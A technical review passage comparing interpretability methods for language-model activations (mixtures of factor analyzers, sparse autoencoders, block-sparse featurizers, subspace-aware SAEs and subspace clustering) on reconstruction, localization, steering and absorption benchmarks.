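Even when all components share the noise covariance $\Psi$, the likelihood is still unbounded in theory, because $\Psi$ can have a different variance for each coordinate. If the noise in one coordinate goes to zero, a component with no loading on that coordinate can collapse onto a point, while the other components each use a loading to model the variation there. In practice there is little to gain, because making the noise in that coordinate ten times smaller adds only 2.3 to the log-density of one activation in 100 million, and nearly all the other components have to give up one of their ten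 loadings.

### What the regions contain

Some regions are narrow. One in Llama centers on the word "National", and its loadings separate sports leagues, historic registers and government bodies. Other regions are broad, such as one for genres of fiction, with loadings for fantasy, television series and crime stories. In Gemma, larger mixtures had more narrow regions, but most of Llama's regions were broad even with 32,000 components.

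These labels came from GPT-5-mini. In a check of 29 regions, human annotators agreed perfectly on whether each region was broad or narrow. They agreed much less on whether a loading tracked meaning or form, with a score of 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

A broad concept such as emotions usually takes up several neighbouring regions. Shafran and colleagues examined 670 components of the 8,000-component mixtures, each with its three nearest neighbours. In 61% of cases at least one neighbour had the same theme, and in 20% all three did. This resembles the splitting that Cai and colleagues proved for mixtures whose components have the wrong shape. The mixture keeps a region's directions together, but someone still has to work out which regions form one concept.

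To compare interpretability, the researchers broke 50 activations per method into parts $v_i$. For the mixture these are the centre and the offset from it, and for an SAE they are the active atoms times their strengths. The score is the share of total length that belongs to the set $\mathcal I$ of interpretable parts:

$$\mathrm{IF}(x)=\frac{\sum_{i\in\mathcal I}\|v_i\|_2}{\sum_i\|v_i\|_2}.$$

The mixtures averaged 0.96 and the SAEs 0.29, but this gap probably overstates the difference because the two were tested differently. An SAE latent passed if its published description fitted the context, whereas an offset passed if annotators saw a theme that the activation's nearest neighbours in the region shared and the most distant points lacked.

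The score also favours centres, because every centre contains the mean activation shared by all texts. An SAE can put that mean in its bias, which the score ignores. If a centre has length 10 and the offset has length 3, the centre alone guarantees a score of 0.77. Even so, a reader of the mixture has only two parts to interpret, compared with dozens for a typical SAE.

### Reconstruction

An activation's code in the mixture is essentially one label and ten coordinates, so one would expect it to reconstruct less well than an SAE. Shafran and colleagues write that the SAEs had lower error in all settings, but the errors they report on 10 million activations from Wikipedia include exceptions:

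| Mean squared error | SAE | MFA, 1,000 | MFA, 8,000 | MFA, 32,000 | K-means, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

At layer 18 of Gemma, the largest mixture did slightly better than the SAE. At layer 8 of Llama, all three mixtures had about a fifth of the SAE's error. But K-means with 1,000 centres also beat the SAE there, with an error of 0.007. An SAE with tens of thousands of latents should easily outperform 1,000 fixed points, so the most likely explanation is a problem with that SAE or with how its inputs were scaled. The SAE was better in the other two cases, by 26% at layer 6 of Gemma and 16% at layer 22 of Llama.

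### Finding where a variable is stored

The localization tests measure whether a method can isolate the part of an activation that carries a particular variable. An experimenter copies that part from one prompt's activation into another's and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should. In the RAVEL benchmark, the variables are a city's continent, country and language. A good method can make the model answer that Paris is in Asia without changing its answer about the language spoken there. In the multiple-choice benchmark MCQA, the variable is the position of the correct answer.

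Desiderata-based masking (DBM) uses labelled examples to learn which units carry the variable. Shafran and colleagues applied it to the mixture's centres and loadings, as the benchmark does to SAE latents. The DBM column below gives results for DBM alone. DAS, the strongest method, uses labels to search for the best subspace directly.

| Accuracy, % | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
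| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

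The mixture beat the SAE on every task and came close to DAS on most of RAVEL. However, the mixtures in this comparison were smaller than those described above, with 25 to 250 components, and were trained separately on the benchmark's own examples. The reported scores are for the best settings. The SAEs had learned from general text, so part of the mixture's lead may come from its training data. The lead also depends on the layer. At layer 8 of Gemma, the SAE scored about 10 to 12 points higher than the mixture on all three RAVEL variables.

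Further experiments tested which parts of the mixture matter by using only its centres, or by replacing it with a single factor analyzer, which has no separate regions. On RAVEL, both did as well as the full mixture, so these variables can be found with either regions or an ordinary subspace. On MCQA, Gemma's accuracy fell from 80% with the full mixture to 39% with the centres alone and 35% with a single factor analyzer.

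Shafran and colleagues take the MCQA result as evidence that harder variables need local structure. But the single factor analyzer had only as many loadings as one component of the mixture, so it had far fewer directions to choose from than the mixture did. PCA, which also uses one set of axes for the whole space, scored 77.9% on Gemma and beat the mixture on Llama. A factor analyzer with more loadings might have done as well.

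### Steering towards a region

To steer a model with the mixture, one moves an activation part of the way to a centre:

$$x\ \to\ (1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\,\mu_k .$$

To steer with an SAE, one usually adds a multiple of an atom to the activation. Shafran and colleagues sampled 250 centres or latents per setting, steered continuations of "I think that", and tried 15 strengths for each. GPT-4o-mini gave the continuations separate ratings from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well they matched the intended concept. The final score combines the two ratings and counts only the best strength.

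On Gemma, the centres' median score was about twice that of the SAE latents. On Llama it was about a third higher, though layer 8 was an exception and lowered the average. Adding components did not steadily improve the scores. The researchers suggest that extra components mostly divide broad concepts into narrower ones, which are no easier to steer towards.

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any of the unsupervised methods, as did ReFT-r1, which learns its directions from labelled examples. On Gemma, the mixtures' text was also less fluent than the SAEs', with average ratings of 0.84 to 0.90 compared with 0.97 to 1.00. This may be because moving an activation towards a centre removes some of the information specific to the current text.

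The advantage over SAEs also depends on the intervention. In a separate test on 100 units at layer 18 of Gemma, the 32,000-component mixture averaged 0.24 when the intervention moved activations towards the centres, but 0.12 when it added the centres as if they were directions. The SAE averaged 0.20 with its usual method. These averages are much closer together than the medians in the main test, and all are low on a scale that goes up to 2.

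The comparison also depends on how well each unit is described, because a latent that steers well towards something its description doesn't mention gets a low score. The researchers used their own procedure to describe the centres but took the latents' descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database.

### One region for every combination

Suppose three independent concepts have ten possible values each, every value has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of one value from each concept. An additive dictionary needs 30 atoms, three active at a time, while a model that gives each activation one label needs up to 1,000 regions.

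The loadings reduce this number. Combinations of five values of the first concept, five of the second and three of the third vary along $4+4+2=10$ dimensions, so one component with ten loadings can reconstruct all 75. Sixteen such components cover all 1,000 combinations. But no component represents a single value, and the loadings within a component may mix the three concepts, since the fit determines only the subspace they span.

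This saving becomes negligible with more concepts. If 30 concepts are present at once, a component with ten loadings can exactly reconstruct at most $2^{10}=1{,}024$ of the $10^{30}$ combinations, while an additive dictionary needs only 300 atoms to represent them all.

Curved concepts raise the same problem, as the anchor points for weekdays and colours showed. Bhalla and colleagues state it as a lemma. Let $\mathcal M_1$ and $\mathcal M_2$ be the manifolds of two concepts, lying in perpendicular subspaces $V_1$ and $V_2$, and let every activation be the sum of a point from each. If every anchor $P_j$ is within $\varepsilon$ of some such sum, then

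$$\operatorname{dist}(P_j,\mathcal M_1)\ \ge\ \min_{m_2\in\mathcal M_2}\|m_2\|-\varepsilon .$$

The proof uses only the part of the anchor that lies in $V_2$. We write $P_j=m_1+m_2+r$, where $r$ has length at most $\varepsilon$. Points on $\mathcal M_1$ have no component in $V_2$, so subtracting any of them from $P_j$ leaves $m_2$ unchanged, up to an error of at most $\varepsilon$.

The lemma doesn't apply if the second concept can be absent, because some activations then lie on $\mathcal M_1$ itself. It also doesn't fully apply to an MFA, whose centres need not be close to any activation. For example, an MFA could have seven components, one centred on each weekday, each with two loadings that span the plane of the colour ring. If the colours average out to zero, each centre lies exactly on the weekday ring. The mixture then separates the two concepts, but it represents the colour plane seven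 times and doesn't indicate that the seven copies are the same plane. Ten loadings can also span the planes of at most five such rings per region.

Mixtures have done poorly on data of this kind. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 128 features, half straight and half curved, with four present at a time, and measured how well the best-matching unit reconstructed each feature's contribution. The MFA explained 38% of the variance, compared with 53% for a TopK SAE that could use as many atoms as the feature had dimensions. Four features can be chosen from 128 in about 10.7 million ways, but there were only 300,000 training examples, so the mixture could not have learned a region for each combination.

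Fel and colleagues describe the MFA as a block-sparse model with exactly one active block. The subspaces it learned were still useful, because adding several together raised the figure to 88%.

On real activations, it is less clear how much worse MFAs are than SAEs at reconstruction. Bhalla and colleagues report that an MFA explained about 55% of the variance at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with at least 84% for the ordinary SAEs, so it left roughly three times as much unexplained. At layer 22, Shafran and colleagues' largest MFA had only 1.2 times the error of their SAE. Differences in layer, SAE and mixture size may all contribute to the gap between the two results.

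### Factorial learning in the 1990s

Hinton and Zemel described this weakness in 1994, before anyone had proposed the MFA. In *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy*, they wrote that a code with one active unit is powerful because it can be very non-linear, but weak because it is purely local. They proposed using several pools of units and choosing one unit from each. With $d$ pools of $m$ units each, there are $m^d$ possible codes, so 30 units in three pools of ten give 1,000 codes, as in the example above.

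The test used 200 small images of curves, each determined by five random heights. With four pools of six units, describing an image took about 25 bits, 7 for the code and 18 for the remaining error. With a single pool of 24 units, it took 40 bits, 4 for the code and 36 for the error. Each of the four pools represented the height of a different segment of the curve.

Saund (1995) made the same distinction between "single-cause" models, such as K-means and ordinary mixtures, and multiple-cause models, in which several cluster centres can be fully active for the same data point.

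Models with several pools are hard to compute exactly. A mixture with 1,000 components requires only 1,000 responsibilities for each point, but with several pools the exact calculation has to consider every combination of units, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of pools. Ghahramani (1994), in *Factorial Learning and the EM Algorithm*, derived a learning algorithm for such models and found the exact version intractable for this reason. He proposed two approximations, one based on random sampling and one that treats the pools as independent. Two years later he and Hinton published the MFA, which avoids the problem by going back to one label per point.

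Hinton and Zemel also treated the pools as independent, and used a network to compute the probabilities in a single pass. An SAE's encoder makes a similar compromise. This part of the history favours SAEs, because researchers in the 1990s had identified the problem with one-label models and proposed letting several units be active together.

### Curvature and the limits of local models

A mixture can also need many regions for a single concept if the concept's manifold bends a lot. *Non-Local Manifold Tangent Learning* (Bengio and Monperrus, 2005) argued that methods which learn each part of a manifold only from nearby data need examples everywhere the manifold changes direction. The number of parts can grow exponentially with the manifold's dimension.

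For example, moving a white pixel to the right across a black picture, one step at a time, produces a one-dimensional sequence of pictures. But each step changes a different pair of pixels, and steps that share no pixel are perpendicular. A component with ten loadings can cover 11 positions exactly, so a row of 1,000 pixels needs 91 components, although the rule for moving the pixel is the same everywhere.

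Bengio and Monperrus proposed training one network to predict the local directions from the position, so that what it learns in one place can help in another. An MFA fits each region's directions using only that region's data. With 32,000 components and 100 million activations, each region gets about 3,100 activations on average. Many loadings track features such as capital letters and punctuation, which the MFA must learn separately in each region where they matter.

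For language models, having too few loadings may be a bigger problem than curvature. A single component with ten loadings can contain the whole ring of weekdays, because the ring lies in a plane. But the K-means error falls slowly from 1,000 to 32,000 centres. If Zador's rule for codebooks applies, this suggests that the activations vary locally along roughly 21 to 28 dimensions, which is more than ten loadings can cover. This range leaves out the doubtful results from layer 8 of Llama, and it is only a rough estimate because the rule is exact only for very large codebooks.

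The K-means error stayed at about 1.3 to 1.5 times the mixture's error at every number of components tested. If the activations lay on curved surfaces of ten or fewer dimensions, this ratio would grow with the number of components, because smaller regions would be flatter. Much of the mixture's error therefore seems to lie in directions beyond its ten loadings. Activations with many features present at once would produce this pattern, but so would unstructured noise.

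### Regions as working units

The objection about combinations matters most when the goal is to list the separate concepts in an activation, and less when the goal is steering. To make a model write about sleep disorders, one can move its activations towards the centre of a region of texts on that topic, and it does no harm if the centre also reflects how such texts are usually written. The model's activations often lie near the centre, whereas adding a large multiple of an atom can push an activation somewhere it would never normally be.

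Real text also contains only a small fraction of all possible combinations. A mixture can assign its regions to the common ones, such as medical writing about sleep, and leave out the rest. This may be why 32,000 regions work as well as they do on models that represent far more combinations. Atticus Geiger co-authored the steering and localization study and both papers that raise the objection, so the two positions are compatible.

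Evidence supports using regions as units for steering in models with up to 8 billion parameters and with up to 32,000 components, but for localization only with up to 250 components. Regions are less suitable for detecting a concept that occurs across many topics, such as formality or deception, because the concept would be spread over thousands of regions and a monitor would have to track all of them.

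Unfamiliar combinations are also a problem for mixtures. An SAE with one atom for French and one for cooking can describe a French recipe even if it has never encountered one, but a mixture has to assign the recipe to an existing region. When an activation lies outside the regions covered in training, the mixture may assign it to the nearest component even if that component fits badly, which Shafran and colleagues name as a key limitation.

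## Subspaces instead of single directions

Mixtures of factor analyzers keep a concept's directions together but assign each activation to a single region. SAEs can add several parts together but don't record which atoms belong to the same concept. Block sparsity does both. It divides the atoms into small groups, or blocks, and limits how many blocks may be active at once. Within an active block, the coordinates can take any values, including negative ones. The reconstruction is

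$$\hat x=\sum_{g\in S}D_g z_g ,$$

where $S$ is the small set of active blocks, $D_g$ holds the $b$ atoms of block $g$, and $z_g$ holds its $b$ coordinates.

The ring of weekdays then needs one block of two atoms instead of 8 or 24 tiles. The length of $z_g$ shows whether a weekday is present, and its angle shows which one. If the activation also contains a colour's hue on a second ring, a second block represents it, for a total of four atoms compared with 48 tiles or 576 anchor points.

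### A penalty on whole blocks

Yuan and Lin introduced the group lasso in 2006 for regression. A variable such as a person's home region enters a regression as several columns, and it makes little sense to keep some of these columns and drop others. Applied to an activation, with blocks of equal size, their method minimises

$$\tfrac12\|x-Dz\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_g\|z_g\|_2 .$$

The penalty adds up the lengths of the blocks' codes, so it can set a whole block to zero, but it has no preference for zeros within an active block. For a single block of perpendicular unit atoms, the best code is

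$$z_g=\max\!\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{\|u_g\|_2},\,0\Big)\,u_g,\qquad u_g=D_g^\top x .$$

This shortens the code by $\lambda$ without turning it, or removes it if it is shorter than $\lambda$.

On the ring with $\lambda=0.1$, two separate atoms coded the point at 45 degrees with a loss of 0.131, and an extra atom lowered this to 0.095. A single block has a loss of 0.095 at every angle. Adding another atom in the same plane can't lower it further, because splitting a vector between two units never reduces the total length. With the group lasso, tiling the ring therefore doesn't reduce the loss once a block spans its plane.

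Independent subspace analysis, which Hyvärinen and Hoyer published in 2000, learns the blocks from data. It maximises the likelihood

$$\log p(x)=\log|\det W|+\sum_g\log p_g\big(\|W_gx\|_2\big),$$

where the rows of $W$ are filters and $W_g$ contains those of block $g$. The probability depends only on the length of each block's output. With a density that falls off exponentially with this length, the sum is the group lasso penalty with its sign reversed.

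On natural images, the blocks behaved like complex cells in the visual cortex, which respond to an edge of a certain orientation anywhere within a small area. Shifting the edge changes the position within the block but hardly changes the length. The method uses the length and discards the position, but someone studying weekdays in a language model needs both. The method also can't handle superposition, because it has only as many filters as the data have dimensions.

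### When the right blocks can be found

Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei (2009), in *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals*, asked when an algorithm is certain to find the active blocks of a known dictionary. Suppose the atoms within each block are perpendicular unit vectors, and let $c$ be the largest cosine between a direction in one block's subspace and a direction in another's. If an activation is an exact sum of $k$ blocks, it is enough that

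$$k<\tfrac12\Big(1+\frac1c\Big).$$

A greedy search then finds the right blocks in at most $k$ steps, and a noise-free version of the group lasso also finds them. When each block has one atom, this limit is the same as the one for ordinary sparse codes.

The condition is easier to satisfy for larger blocks than for separate atoms. With four active blocks of two atoms, $c$ must be below 0.143. If the same code is treated as eight separate atoms, every similarity must be below 0.067. Any dictionary that achieves this has a $c$ of at most 0.133, so it also meets the block condition.

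Dictionaries trained on language models are far from meeting even the easier condition. Dalili and Mahdavi trained one on GPT-2 with 2,048 blocks of six atoms each and ten blocks active at a time, so the condition requires $c$ to be below 0.053. Among the 500 most active blocks, the median pair had a largest cosine of 0.131. No dictionary of this shape could meet the condition, because any 2,048 six-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space include a pair with a cosine of at least about 0.086.

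### Block-sparse featurizers

The block-sparse featurizers (BSFs) of Fel and colleagues learn the blocks with an encoder, as an SAE does. There are three versions:

- The vanilla version computes $W_{\mathrm{enc}}x+b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and keeps the $k$ blocks with the longest codes.
- The Grassmannian version also keeps the $k$ longest but uses the atoms as the encoder, $z=\gamma D^\top x$, with a single learned scale $\gamma$. The atoms within a block must be perpendicular unit vectors.
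- The group lasso version applies the shortening formula above, with a learned threshold for each block, and adds the penalty on lengths.

None of them uses a ReLU. A ReLU would allow only positive combinations of a block's atoms, so two perpendicular atoms would cover just a quarter of the ring.

Fel and colleagues compared these versions with other methods, including SMixAE, on the artificial four-feature sums that MFAs had handled poorly. Francel proposed SMixAE in 2026 to find manifolds in language models. SMixAE passes the activation through many small networks called experts, each of which compresses its part to a few numbers, and keeps the experts with the largest outputs across a batch.

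| Method | Variance of a feature explained by its best-matching unit |
|---|---|
| MFA | 38% |
| TopK SAE, with as many atoms as the feature has dimensions | 53% |
| SMixAE | 71% |
| SMixAE, modified | 85% |
| MFA, decoded additively | 88% |
| The three BSFs | 93–97% |
| Least squares with the true subspaces | 99% |

The modified SMixAE has no rectifier and selects experts separately for each activation. Additive decoding of the MFA discards the responsibilities. For each activation, it picks the $k$ best-fitting subspaces and finds their coordinates jointly by least squares, optionally followed by further training. The improvement shows that the one-label rule accounted for most of the MFA's error. Fel and colleagues call this decoding a heuristic because it contradicts the probability model used to fit the mixture. Additive decoding appears to be untested on language models.

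The comparison favours BSFs because the data follow exactly the model they assume, and each method's score comes from its best settings. In a follow-up, *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) built data of the same kind and trained Grassmannian BSFs with 256 blocks of three atoms, four active at a time. These explained 77% of the variance on average, compared with 36% for an SAE with the same number of parameters.

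### Blocks that split

The missing variance came largely from features that had split between blocks. Across ten seeds, it took one, two or more than eight blocks to capture 80% of a feature's variance. Every feature fitted into a single block in at least one run, so all of them could be captured. The blocks of two runs matched closely, except for the features that split.

This splitting differs from tiling because two blocks that shared a feature usually covered perpendicular parts of its subspace rather than different stretches of the manifold. Halving or doubling the number of blocks did not prevent the splitting. When eight blocks were active for only four features, every feature split, similar to the dilution that occurs in SAEs with too many active latents.

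Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. The two blocks in a pair began to specialise in the feature at about the same time, and their subspaces grew more similar before moving apart. Jerpelea and Ananthram's tentative explanation is that each block gets its gradients from the cases on which it is active, which reinforces whatever already distinguishes it from the other.

Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, makes similar blocks compete. It goes through the blocks from longest to shortest and skips any whose subspace overlaps noticeably with that of a block already chosen. If two blocks compete repeatedly, both learn to reconstruct the whole feature and their overlap grows. Once the overlap passes a higher threshold, the block with more wins keeps the feature permanently. In the published test, which uses only artificial data, this raised the share of well-recovered manifolds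 from 77% to 90% when features were correlated. On the image models DINOv3 and CLIP, they trained ordinary BSFs without Tournament Top-K, and most features were spread over several blocks.

### How large a block should be

Reconstruction can't determine the block size, because it always improves when blocks get larger. Fel and colleagues used description length instead. For $G$ blocks with $k$ active, the number of bits per activation is

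$$L(x)=\log_2\binom{G}{k}+L(z)+L(r)+\frac{L(D)}{N}.$$

The terms are the bits needed to encode which blocks are active, their coordinates, the remaining error $r$, and the dictionary, whose bits are divided over $N$ tokens. Identifying 16 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 148 bits. With four atoms per block, that is 64 active coordinates out of 16,384 atoms, and an SAE with the same numbers needs about 600 bits to identify its active latents.

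On DINOv3 activations, with 20% of the variance allowed as error, the Grassmannian version gave the shortest descriptions when its blocks had two to four dimensions. These were shorter than the SAE's at every dictionary width and sparsity tested. But the comparison doesn't test the saving in the example above, because it holds the number of units and the number of active units fixed. Blocks of three dimensions then have three times as many atoms and active coordinates as the SAE, and identifying the active units takes the same number of bits in both. For the vanilla version, the best block size was between one and three, so in some settings single directions were as good as or better than blocks.

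Fel and colleagues also gave each block up to 16 dimensions and measured how many it used. Their summary for a wider audience, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun), describes most concepts in DINOv3 as two- to four-dimensional, based on the average stable rank of 32,000 of them. Stable rank compares a block's total variation with the variation along its strongest direction, so weaker directions contribute little. Blocks of 16 in the vanilla and Grassmannian versions used about ten dimensions by another measure in the paper, effective rank, which gives weaker directions more weight.

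In the image model Inception v1, a single 16-dimensional block was active for curves of every orientation, while individual neurons and SAE latents each covered only some orientations. A simple ring would need two dimensions, but the block also contained patterns that repeat every 180 and every 120 degrees, so it took six dimensions to account for 89% of its variance.

If features differ in dimension, a dictionary should contain blocks of different sizes. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried a mix of one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks and could not get it to work. Larger blocks tend to have codes with larger norms, so they were selected even for one-dimensional features. When the researchers corrected for size, one-dimensional blocks were selected too often. Two other selection rules also failed, although the researchers calculated that an ideal assignment of features to blocks would have given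 a lower loss than equal-sized blocks.

*Dictionary Optimization for Block-Sparse Representations* (2010) presents an extension of K-SVD that learns both the dictionary and blocks of varying sizes, given only a maximum block size. When that maximum is one, the algorithm is the same as K-SVD. K-SVD now runs on millions of activations, so the extension might be practical too, but no one appears to have published an attempt.

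### Blocks that merge unrelated features

A block that is too large can contain more than one feature. A single block of two atoms perfectly reconstructs all seven toy texts about French and cooking, but it merges the two features, and sparsity does not favor separating them. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three straight features in a single block. They also trained a shared block dictionary for two models and found that a block often combined a feature unique to the first model with an unrelated feature unique to the second.

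Merging is a bigger problem because the axes within a block are arbitrary. The penalty depends only on the length of a block's code, so each block has the same rotation ambiguity as factor analysis. Fel and colleagues choose axes by running principal component analysis (PCA) on what the block contributes. The choice hardly matters for the weekday ring, which has the same shape from every angle. But in the merged toy block, PCA would return the two diagonals, neither of which matches a feature.

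### Subspace-aware SAEs on language models

Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware SAE (SASA) applies the same idea to language models. Its gate keeps the $s$ groups with the longest codes, as in the vanilla BSF. The loss is

$$\frac1n\sum_i\|x_i-\hat x_i\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_g\|D_gE_g\|_* ,$$

where $E_g$ contains the encoder weights of group $g$. The matrix $D_gE_g$ turns an activation into the group's contribution, and its nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of its singular values. Penalising this sum shrinks a group's weak directions, so a group of six atoms can in principle settle on a two-dimensional subspace.

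The penalty adjusts the dimension only partly. In a test on artificial features of known dimension, with ten atoms per group, it reduced the average rank for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2 and left the rank for eight-dimensional ones near 8. This is an improvement, but groups with an average rank of 4.2 still have plenty of room for unrelated features.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that when a single feature is spread evenly over a sphere, every optimal solution uses one group for the whole feature instead of splitting it. This holds if groups are large enough, only one is active, and the penalty is positive but not too strong. The proof doesn't cover activations that contain several features at once, where the encoder also has to select the right groups.

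SASA was compared with three types of SAE on GPT-2 small. Each method used 24,576 atoms, 120 active coordinates and 300 million training tokens. SASA's atoms were divided into 4,096 groups of six, with 20 groups active.

| | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption, first letters | 21.7% | 25.3% | 37.5% | 11.3% |
| Absorption, concept families | 52.7% | 55.2% | 46.4% | 23.9% |
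| Next-token prediction preserved | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Accuracy of automatic explanations | 86.3% | 87.7% | 88.4% | 83.2% |

Absorption here measures how much of a concept's representation comes from latents other than its main ones. The concept families include weekdays, countries and colours, which makes this one of the few absorption tests that go beyond spelling.

SASA loses 1.3% of the model's predictive performance, three to four times as much as the SAEs, although its drop in reconstruction quality looks small. It can choose only 20 groups per token, whereas an SAE can choose any 120 latents.

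SASA's advantage on first-letter absorption also depends on the settings. With 60 active coordinates, BatchTopK had slightly less absorption than SASA. With 49,152 atoms, TopK had less than SASA at both 60 and 120 active coordinates. The Matryoshka result is also surprising because other researchers found that nested dictionaries greatly reduce first-letter absorption, so that baseline may not have been as strong as it could be.

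SASA had the lowest average absorption on concept families at both of the larger dictionary widths and every sparsity tested, although its lead almost disappeared with 49,152 atoms and 240 active coordinates. The test favours SASA because it treats each SASA group as one unit but scores SAE latents separately, and a wider unit is less likely to miss a case. With groups of two atoms instead of six, SASA's absorption rose to 43.4%, close to that of the best SAE.

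A fairer test gave every method six coordinates to identify which member of a family was present, such as which weekday. SASA was right 86.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the best SAE. This is the better evidence that a group keeps a concept's internal variation together.

On Mistral-7B, SASA reduced first-letter absorption from 66.1% to 25.9%, with half as many atoms as a published SAE and slightly better reconstruction. But that SAE was an older ReLU type that Dalili and Mahdavi had not trained, so the groups may not account for the whole difference. SASA also scattered the months less. Two groups supplied 67% of the activation among the groups that responded to month names, while the SAE's twelve main latents supplied 28%. One of SASA's groups contained the complete ring of months.

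The groups also affected the model's output. In prompts that should end with a month, removing the month group's subspace from an earlier activation lowered the probability of a month name from 86% to 41%. In other prompts, adding a vector from that subspace raised that probability from 6% to 79%, while vectors from other groups or random directions raised it to 8% at most. The controls did not include SAE latents, so the experiment does not show that the group works better than an SAE for steering.

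It can still be unclear what counts as one concept. A group in GPT-2 was active on days, months, years and seasons, which occupied separate areas within it. One could call this a single concept of calendar time or several merged concepts, and neither the absorption score nor the reconstruction determines which description is right. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity may suit language less well than images.

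The largest tests on language models used 49,152 atoms on GPT-2 small and 32,768 atoms in 4,096 groups on Mistral-7B. The largest SAE on GPT-4 had 16 million latents, about 4,000 times as many units as SASA had groups on Mistral. BSFs had up to 32,768 blocks, closer to the size of public SAEs, but on DINOv3, an image model. Jerpelea and Ananthram's newer tests on real activations also use image models and are smaller. Nobody appears to have published a larger test on a language model, so we don't know whether blocks keep their advantage at the sizes where SAEs have the most trouble with dead latents and splitting.

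### Dividing up the whole space

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the activation space itself into perpendicular subspaces, without a dictionary. They rotate all activations with one matrix $R$ and cut the rotated coordinates into consecutive pieces. With $h_n^{(s)}$ for piece $s$ of activation $n$, and $h_{n^*}^{(s)}$ for its nearest neighbour among the other activations, they choose the rotation that minimises

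$$\frac1N\sum_s\sum_n \operatorname{dist}\big(h_n^{(s)},\,h_{n^*}^{(s)}\big).$$

The method relies on mutually exclusive features. For example, the previous token can be "the" or "under" but not both, so a model can store all the possibilities in one subspace with little interference. If a piece contains only this subspace, its points lie along a limited number of lines and have close neighbours. If it also contains part of another subspace, the points spread over all combinations of features from both and move further apart. Huang and Hahn start with many small pieces and merge any two that still share too much information.

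Hinton and Zemel's 1994 pools had a similar structure, with one choice from each pool. The perpendicular subspaces also resemble those of independent subspace analysis. In both methods, the subspaces together can have no more dimensions than the activations.

In GPT-2 small, the subspaces often had consistent meanings, such as the current token, the previous token, the position in the text or the topic. Huang and Hahn tested them on five pieces of information whose role in the model was already known. They replaced one subspace at a time with its value from another prompt and measured how concentrated the effect was in a few subspaces, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their partition averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built from clusters of SAE latents and 0.21 for a random rotation. The average includes scores corrected for the size and variance of the subspaces. Without these corrections,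 the SAE clusters did better than the partition in two of the five tests.

They also tried the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, using prompts that contradict a fact the model learned in training. In Qwen, a 256-dimensional subspace influenced whether the model answered from memory, and a separate 64-dimensional one influenced whether it copied the answer from the prompt. The mechanism in these models is unknown, so this is weaker evidence than the tests on GPT-2.

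The smallest pieces have 32 dimensions, so GPT-2's 768 dimensions can hold at most 24 of them. A piece for the current token has to represent thousands of tokens, and a two-dimensional ring of weekdays would be only a small part of one piece. The method can therefore show where a model stores a broad type of information, but another method is needed to find the individual concepts within a piece.

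## Grouping fragments back into one concept

Most published SAEs do not group latents into blocks, so anyone studying a whole concept with them has to work out after training which latents belong together. Older methods also assemble wholes from pieces. Sparse subspace clustering links points that lie in the same subspace, and alignment methods join many local models into one coordinate system.

### From sparse links to clusters

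The full subspace clustering algorithm, as Elhamifar and Vidal (2012), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering*, set it out three years after a first version, has three steps:

1. Write each point as the combination of other points with the smallest total absolute weight, and divide its weights by the largest one.
2. Link points $i$ and $j$ with strength $W_{ij}=|c_{ij}|+|c_{ji}|$, so that a link exists if either point appears in the other's code.
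3. Cut the resulting graph into groups by spectral clustering.

Spectral clustering starts from the matrix $I-T^{-1/2}WT^{-1/2}$, where the diagonal matrix $T$ holds each point's total link strength. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues give each point a few coordinates, which are similar for points with many strong paths between them. K-means then groups the points by these coordinates. Each separate piece of the graph adds one zero eigenvalue, so in principle the number of zero eigenvalues is the number of subspaces.

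On the toy texts, the French recipe is linked to both $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$, which joins everything into one piece. Spectral clustering therefore has to cut one of two equally strong links.

Elhamifar and Vidal tested the method on videos of two or three moving objects, using it to sort about 270 to 400 tracked points by object. On average, it put 2.2% of points in the wrong group. They gave every method the number of objects, because estimating it from the eigenvalues is often unreliable when the data are noisy.

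### When links never cross subspaces

Subspaces are independent if their dimensions add up to the dimension of the space they span together. When subspaces are independent and the points in each one span it, no link connects points from different subspaces, however the points are otherwise distributed. Superposition rules out independence, because a model with more features than dimensions can't give all of them independent subspaces.

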